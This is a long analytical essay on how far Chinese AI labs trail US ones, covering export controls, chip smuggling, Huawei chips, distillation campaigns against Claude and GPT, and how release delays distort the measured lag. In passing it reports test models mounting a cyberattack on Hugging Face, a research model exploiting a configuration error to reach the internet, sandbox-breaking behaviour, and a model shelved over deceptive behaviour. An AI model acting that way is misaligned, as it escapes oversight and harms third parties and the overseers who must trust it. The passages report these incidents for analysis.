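The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Nvidia continued to sell slower chips there that were designed to comply. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these, the H800. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

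Smugglers supplied many more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of China's total and about as much as xAI had at the time. The interval is wide because nobody knows how much of the smuggling authorities and journalists have discovered. Public allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, although some of those chips may never have reached China.

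Legal sales of Nvidia chips inside China have since virtually stopped, partly because the two governments' rules conflict. US regulators require Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

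Resuming large chip exports to China would change the balance of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so those exports would also more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

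### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to import. Before November 2026, US rules generally let them use data centres in other countries over the internet, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. In 2025 the US government warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies, but the warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

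Since 19 November, a new US rule has required suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide, to a single data centre or to several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips that a data centre already owns can come under the rule if it starts using them this way. The rule also covers training models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

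The limit equals about 750 H100s. Running at 30% of their top speed, those chips would take about 20 months to complete a pre-training run the size Cunningham estimates for K3. Without a licence, a Chinese lab could still rent enough computing power for small experiments, but not enough to train a competitive flagship model.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all overseas access, the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to 12 or more, because China doesn't have enough available capacity to replace what it rents abroad. Moonshot has been trying to rent more in Europe, but the rule covers European data centres too. The Information reported that it has also scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

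The rule can't have caused most of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, because Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and the rule took effect only on the 19th. Tom's Hardware blames reduced access to chips, while Reuters' sources attribute the delay so far partly to US labs' defences against distillation. The sources say the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Companies that were already renting out capacity above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so some of Moonshot's and Z.ai's suppliers may be able to continue until mid-February.

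### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but its chips are much slower. The table compares Huawei's best 2026 chip with two of Nvidia's, using figures from Epoch AI (2026) and Tom's Hardware. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.

| Chip | Speed at 4-bit precision | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 petaflops | 4 terabytes per second |
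| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 petaflops | 8 terabytes per second |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 35 petaflops (50 for running models) | 19 to 22 terabytes per second |

At 8-bit precision, Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei is less far behind in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. Cunningham therefore estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Ascend chips for running models, but eight to ten for training them.

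Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4%. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

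The shortage affects even Huawei's most important customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models and has no current plan to train on them.

Huawei's own data centre in the same region has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for more sites like this, but it lacks the chips and memory to fill them.

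### Has a Chinese lab trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips?

No public evidence confirms that any Chinese lab has pre-trained a frontier model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Reuters later reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, and Huawei said much the same, but neither established that the chips were used for pre-training. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training.

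Meituan has the strongest claim to have trained a large model on Chinese chips. It says it used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Cunningham checked this claim by estimating how long the training would take. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, it would require about 10^25 operations. Meituan said each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out Huawei's newer models and points to the Ascend 910B or something similar. The run would take about 33 days on 50,000 of those chips at 30% of their top speed.

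The claim is therefore plausible, but Meituan hasn't said how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures, and outsiders can't verify its account. LongCat also scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, on third-party benchmarks, so it is not a leading model.

A lab could probably train a model as large as K3 on Chinese chips if it were willing to wait. Cunningham estimates that the final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. He thinks the whole project, including experiments and post-training, would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. The lower figure is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch estimates will be produced in 2026, so one lab might get that many, but several labs couldn't.

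### Have the export controls failed?

Chinese labs appear to have stayed close despite several rounds of tighter US export controls. Their models were an average of seven months behind from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are similar. The controls may even have pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute after the 2022 controls. Chinese developers also copied code for open language models more often around major US policy announcements, with a rise of 0.143 copies per project per week for Chinese projects, compared with 0.012 for American ones. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the controls caused the change. Copying code is also weak evidence of better flagship models.

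The other reading is that the controls work with a delay. Chinese labs trained their models while they could still buy slower Nvidia chips, use smuggled ones and rent the best ones abroad. Huawei made chips from stockpiles of foreign components that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. So the small lag shows that Chinese labs could keep up with limited access to American technology, but not that they could keep up without it. The controls may also have worked all along by keeping Chinese labs from closing the gap. A steady lag can't rule that out, because nobody knows how well those labs would have done with more chips.

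The evidence so far better fits the view that the controls' effects are delayed, especially Moonshot's reliance on rented chips and DeepSeek's decision not to train on its planned Huawei cluster. If the rental rule holds and Chinese labs still release competitive models every six months through 2027, the case that the controls have failed will be much stronger. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because US labs strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months.

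## How much of the progress comes from training on US models' outputs?

US government agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI development, while Nathan Lambert of Interconnects doesn't consider it the main factor. Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude in the summer of 2026 to four Chinese labs, but it can't say precisely how much the labs' models gained. Distillation probably helped most with coding and tool use, but the evidence that it accounts for most of the progress is weak.

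### What an outsider can copy

In its strict form, distillation uses the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text about counting web pages reads "divide by ten and round", and the teacher gives "up" 80%, "down" 15% and everything else 5%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, typically by minimising

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. From this one position the student learns which word is best, which alternative is plausible, and which thousands of words make no sense.

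Someone who sees only the teacher's text gets a single word at each position. Estimating the 15% with a standard error of 2 points would take about 320 samples of that word, and a long answer contains thousands of such positions. Anyone can read the full probabilities from an open-weight model, but developers of closed models don't release them. A lab can therefore use the strict form to make a small version of its own flagship, but Chinese labs can't use it on Claude or GPT.

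Chinese labs can train their models on US models' answers, which show how to lay out a solution, when to call a tool and what a good result looks like. This training can also make reinforcement learning work on tasks that were previously too hard. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. If training on a US model's solutions raises the success rate to 20%, 97% of batches contain a success. The model can then improve by practice, perhaps beyond the US model.

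A stronger model can also grade a weaker one's work, which scaling01 says can already count as distillation. A score out of ten carries much less information than a full solution, but it applies to the weaker model's own attempts, including mistakes the stronger model would never make. The stronger model can also grade essays and business reports, which a program can't check. The weaker model picks up the stronger one's preferences, including the bad ones.

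Training on a US model's outputs doesn't give a lab that model's parameters, or its skill on questions those outputs don't cover. The lab still needs a capable base model and enough chips to train and run it.

### The allegations

OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US labs' work. It wrote that Chinese developers had moved on to longer processes that combine generated data, cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A day later, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini.

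Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax made over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The next disclosure was far larger. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic accused seven labs based in China, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's February figures with those from September, which come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

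| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two figures can't be added.

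The number of exchanges may also overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, including about 300,000 from Moonshot in ten days. Some exchanges were therefore used to answer customers, although the labs could also have kept those answers for training.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked a core group of the people involved to Moonshot, and raised the possibility that the campaign helped to train Kimi K3. The timing mostly rules that out, because K3 opened to users on 16 July and the burst of activity that OpenAI reported, up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000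 users, came on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot could have used data from those requests for K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

The White House warned in April of distillation on an "industrial scale", and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as DW reported. The strongest official claim came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six labs and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

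Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

They also wrote that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3. That left time for a last round of post-training, but Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 came out.

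### Denials and interests

Beijing rejects the accusations as baseless. In September it threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, as The Business Times reported. That may be true, but a lab can still train a new architecture on another model's answers. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in September, nor did Z.ai in October.

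The accusers have interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation behind the advisory, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls are failing, because that progress depends "in significant part" on US models. US companies also train on Chinese models' outputs. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware.

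These interests are a reason for caution mainly about claims of how much the labs gained. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and OpenAI separately reported a campaign linked to Moonshot. Outsiders can't check the logs, but it would be surprising if no such activity had taken place. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not precisely quantify them, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

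### Do the volumes prove a large role?

The agencies infer that distillation is central partly from its scale. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 usable tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3. Claude's answers therefore can't have replaced pre-training. But post-training needs far fewer examples, though of much higher quality. Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would have 1.5 million worked examples from one of the strongest models available.

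The number of exchanges doesn't match how well the models perform, though. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba made 44 times as many exchanges as Z.ai. But in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was clearly better than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in July. Anthropic lists Qwen 3.7 among the models that Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning.

Z.ai may have chosen its questions better, or Alibaba's data may have helped later, in Qwen4-Max. Anthropic also sees only the campaigns it detects on its own service, so Z.ai may have taken more answers from other US models. But if the number of answers mattered most, Alibaba should have had the best Chinese model last summer.

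### Faster gains on one index

scaling01 looked for a date when large-scale distillation might have begun and found that Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since August to October 2025. This is odd at first sight, because US labs have more chips and data. The index stops at 100, which slows the leaders down, but Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak speeds after scaling01 corrected for that.

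The pattern is much weaker on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scaling01 measured gains of 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, even excluding Claude Mythos Preview. If distillation had greatly raised the general ability of Chinese models, these rates should reflect it too.

Training on US models' outputs may have had a narrower effect, mainly on agentic and coding skills. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Copying those skills would raise a model's score on that index more than on Epoch's, but so would reinforcement learning on similar tasks. scaling01 calls the method a poor way to tell when distillation happened, and also notes that catching up is easier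 than leading and that the comparison singles out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

The dates are also little help in estimating how much this training contributed. The US agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024, well before the speed-up. Other labs may have started later or worked on a larger scale, but the speed-up alone can't show which of several causes produced it.

### Does weak hacking ability point to copied answers?

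US labs train their models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. A Chinese model trained mainly on those models' answers would get few examples of successful attacks, which could explain why K3 was so much weaker on the British and American cyber tests than in coding. The same gap would appear without any distillation if Moonshot had too few training environments for attacks or chose to leave such material out, as it later did for K3.1 Pro.

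GLM-5.3 weakens the argument further. Anthropic says that Z.ai took cyber capabilities from US models to develop it, and a US government testing centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried Fable, gave up because of its defences, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If both accounts are right, a lab can distil cyber skills despite the filters. K3's poor results and GLM-5.3's good ones can't both count as signs of distillation without further evidence to explain the difference.

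### What post-training can and can't show

Lambert argues that distillation plays a small role, citing GLM-5.3's gains from post-training and saying that a lab can't distil training environments or the systems that run them. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

Lambert is right that a lab can't get a working training system by collecting answers, but it can get help building one. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that Alibaba used it to develop training infrastructure and advance research on environments. This is ordinary engineering help that paying customers get, rather than distillation in the usual sense. A Chinese lab that loses access to Claude would lose that help too.

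GLM-5.3's gains also don't distinguish between the two explanations, because training on a teacher model's answers is itself post-training. Anthropic dates Z.ai's exchanges to June and July, between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A few million good solutions could have given the model its first successes on hard tasks, and reinforcement learning could have produced the rest of the gain. Z.ai could just as easily have made most of the gain without those solutions. Lambert wrote in August, before Anthropic published its count for Z.ai, though he already accepted that Chinese labs could be collecting US models' reasoning at scale.

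K3's wins over US models, such as its lead on SWE Marathon, don't prove that it wasn't trained on their outputs, because a lab can discard a teacher model's failures. If the teacher solves 60% of tasks, and the lab samples three attempts at each and keeps only solutions that pass a check, the lab gets correct solutions to 94% of the tasks, assuming the attempts are independent. The student model then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces.

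### Have tighter defences slowed Chinese labs?

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, filter suspicious requests and block repeat offenders. The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The estimate covers reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data, but not every answer a lab might train on.

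Chinese labs reportedly switched to training on other US models' outputs. The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train the October update of V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) stresses that nobody has published technical evidence for this. In November a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that OpenAI's data had also become harder to get, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta.

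If these reports are accurate, the labs keep looking for new sources of US outputs, which suggests they find the data useful, but cheap data can be worth collecting even if it adds little. The two October releases can't show whether Anthropic's defences worked, because both came within two weeks of its announcement and the labs could have gathered their data earlier or from Astra.

The clearest sign of a slowdown is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one of Reuters' unnamed sources blamed partly on better defences. But GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as Z.ai's previous models, which alone could easily have delayed it. Reuters' source on Moonshot says the defences have slowed that company too. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says DeepSeek is now dealing with the same problem. These accounts come from people who may know the labs' plans, but they include no estimate of how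 much time the labs lost.

### What would settle it

The months after October offer a partial test. US labs had tightened their defences by then, but some Chinese labs may still be able to rent chips abroad until about mid-February. If labs that still have their computing power slow down before mid-February, that would suggest their progress had depended on distillation. The evidence would be stronger if the labs that had relied most on Claude slowed the most. The test fails if those labs switch to Gemini or Meta's models.

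Only a large effect would show up this way. Suppose the best Chinese score on Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, and half of that comes from distillation. If the defences stopped distillation completely, Chinese models would score 3.5 points lower after six months than they otherwise would have, which is about three months of progress at the pace of OpenAI's models. If distillation contributes only a tenth, the difference would be 0.7 points, which is too small to notice because the 90% confidence interval for K3's score is more than 4 points wide.

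A direct experiment could measure smaller effects. A lab would train two copies of one base model with the same amount of computing power, include US models' answers in the training data for only one, and compare the two on private tests. It would need to repeat this with different amounts of reinforcement learning, because the answers may matter less as that training continues. Chinese labs are best placed to run the experiment, but publishing it would mean admitting to the practice they are accused of. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with an open-weight base model and a teacher model whose licence allows training on its outputs.

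## Do release dates hide part of the lag?

Release dates probably hide a month or more of the lag. Evaluators measure the lag between public releases, and US labs seem to hold back finished models longer than Chinese labs do. In 2026, safety work and government orders delayed the public release of several US models by weeks or months. But unreleased models only partly explain why Kimi K3 looked level with the US leaders in July, because K3 was already behind a publicly available model.

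### Correcting for the wait

Suppose a US lab finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. A Chinese lab finishes an equally capable model on 20 August and releases it on 1 September. The public lag is 184 days, but the Chinese lab finished 231 days after the US one. The difference comes from the two waits, 59 days in the US and 12 in China:

true lag = public lag + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release

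The lag between public release dates is accurate if both labs wait equally long before releasing their models. The relevant US delay is the one for the older model that the Chinese model has just matched, so holding back a newer US model doesn't affect the lag until a Chinese model matches it.

Labs rarely publish the dates needed for this correction, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives some. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's systems, then opened it to staff on 24 February. It announced the model on 7 April, with access limited to selected partners. Anthropic therefore had a usable version at least 42 days before the announcement. The gap may be shorter for the finished model because, as scaling01 points out, the February version may not be the one Anthropic later described.

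GLM-5.3 is a rough example. It came out on 14 August, 129 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and almost matched that model in Anthropic's small test of software exploits. If we treat the two as equal on that test and assume that Z.ai waited a week to release its model, the true lag is 129 + 42 − 7 = 164 days, or 5.4 months instead of 4.2.

A week is consistent with an estimate by Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who thinks Z.ai probably takes days to release a model while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, though he gives no dates to support this. scaling01 suggests a smaller correction, in which more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month to the lag. The table applies several assumptions to a public lag of six months.

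| US delay | Chinese delay | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days, as for Mythos Preview | 7 days | 7.1 months |
| 90 days | 7 days | 8.7 months |
| 42 days | 42 days | 6.0 months |
| 14 days | 30 days | 5.5 months |

Ninety days is probably too high an estimate of the time between Anthropic finishing a recent model and releasing it. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so Anthropic would have had to finish it by 11 August, three weeks before it released the weaker Fable 5.1. One or two months is more plausible, and outside testing takes up some of that time. UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

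Lambert argues that Chinese labs use these weeks to keep improving their benchmark scores, and that this is probably the main reason they stay at the frontier. That seems too strong. At the pace scaling01 measured for OpenAI and Anthropic, models gain about 2 points on Epoch's index in 42 days, while the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points in the spring. Faster release can make a lab that is seven or eight months behind look six months behind, but it can't explain how a lab with a small fraction of the computing power got that close.

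The correction also doesn't show what would have happened if US labs had released their models sooner. Chinese labs could then have started training on those models' outputs sooner and might have caught up earlier.

### What US labs held back in 2026

Some of the year's events kept a finished model from the public, while others stopped a lab from finishing one. The correction should count only the first kind, because a pause in training delays the model's completion as well as its release and so reduces the lab's real lead.

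| Event | What it delayed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Release | Only vetted organisations can use the latest Mythos model |
| Claude Fable 5 suspended, June | Neither; it interrupted access after release | Fable 5.2 is open to all users |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer and September | Training, and probably later releases | Training resumed on 1 October |
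| OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra, August | Both | Released on 3 September, with limits on advanced cyber features |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

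The restriction has mattered much less for general ability since June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Fable and Mythos now share an underlying model, but Fable blocks most risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the public gets almost all of the model's skill at that kind of work. Fable passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the public doesn't get the newer model's cyber skills. Public models therefore understate the US lead in hacking far more than in ordinary work, although the British and American government tests avoid this problem by including Mythos Preview.

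Suspending a model after launch, as happened with Fable 5, takes it away from customers but doesn't change a lag counted from first release. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos models to government directives. Mythos 5 also fell under export controls, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations once the government approved.

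OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when models it was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. OpenAI reported "delays to frontier research" but said some research continued. Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it monitors.

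OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses total about 25 days, so they could have reduced OpenAI's real lead by at most that much, not counting the longer wait for the largest run.

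OpenAI delayed both the training and the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a danger threshold in its safety rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company slowed development and told the White House it planned to delay the release. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

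OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. On 18 August, the company was still training and testing Astra and had paused many of those jobs until it could move them to safer systems, so not all of the 27 days can count as a wait before release.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI scrapped its release because the model didn't meet safety standards, according to a New York Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Calling a model finished overstates what a lab has if the lab can't trust it enough to sell it. Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic's staff and partners were using it.

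OpenAI then went 75 days between Astra releases. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API on the same day. OpenAI says the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Do Chinese labs hold models back too?

Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages. It planned to let selected security partners evaluate the model before giving broader access. On launch day only subscribers to its coding plan could use it, with the API to follow and the weights due two weeks later. Only the time before the first outside access counts as a delay here. The wait for the weights affects people who want to run the model themselves, but it doesn't add to the lag.

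Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and the full service on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Some users therefore had access five days before the launch date in the table of releases.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), which creates another problem. A comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, like Epoch's in the spring, would leave the model out or even count it on the American side. Such comparisons could make China look further behind as more Chinese flagships are released without open weights. By 4 December, Alibaba had published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*), but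 that is little evidence of what the flagship can do.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro before it was finished. The August version scored almost five times as high on DeepSWE as the April preview. An American lab might have waited until August to release the model.

Chinese labs may be starting to wait longer before releasing their models. Alibaba added stronger security measures to Qwen4-Max, following similar moves by Tencent and Moonshot, according to The Straits Times. If each Chinese release starts to need a month of safety work, the correction to the lag for release delays could shrink to almost nothing.

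Several Chinese models are overdue, but they seem to be unfinished rather than withheld. According to reports on GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, the delays come from scarce computing power and reduced access to US models' outputs, both of which slow training. In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly much stronger than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has in-house. Outsiders can't check this, and a strong unreleased Chinese model would mean the true lag is shorter than it appears. But Z.ai's share price rises with its benchmark scores, so the company has little reason to withhold a better model.

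### Why July looked like parity and the autumn didn't

When K3 came out on 16 July, Axios listed GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the systems US labs were still building. The blogger scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been public.

This is only partly convincing. Opus 5 came out later that month, so Anthropic had almost certainly finished it when K3 appeared. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, the date on its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). If the gap between first internal use and release was as long as it was for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff first used Fable 5.1 around 21 July, five days after K3's launch. GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly unfinished when K3 launched, because OpenAI was still training it a month later.

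K3 also trailed a model that was already public, Fable 5, which had come out five weeks earlier. On Epoch's index, scaling01's estimate for K3 was 4.5 points below Fable 5's score. The estimate for the restricted Mythos Preview was only one point above Fable 5's score. By July, then, Anthropic's restriction was hiding very little general ability, and K3's apparent parity came mostly from tests that suited it.

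Release timing did help that impression last. OpenAI launched no new top model in the 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Astra on 3 September. Meanwhile, Moonshot released K3, DeepSeek released the full version of V4 Pro and Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Opus 5 was the main American reply, and it led K3 by only 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

Release timing favoured US labs in the autumn. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within three days of each other, and Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed by mid-November. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Moonshot responded with K3.1 Pro, which reused K3's base model, and Z.ai didn't release its much larger GLM-5.5.

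The delayed summer releases can explain part of the jump in September, but not the 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis in November. By then a newer model, Fable 5.2, led the index, and the index had changed its tests. Astra's delay will affect the measured lag only when a Chinese model matches Astra. A lag counted from Astra's release on 3 September will then be too short by however long the finished model waited for release.

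## What does the lag say about the pace of AI progress, and where is it heading?

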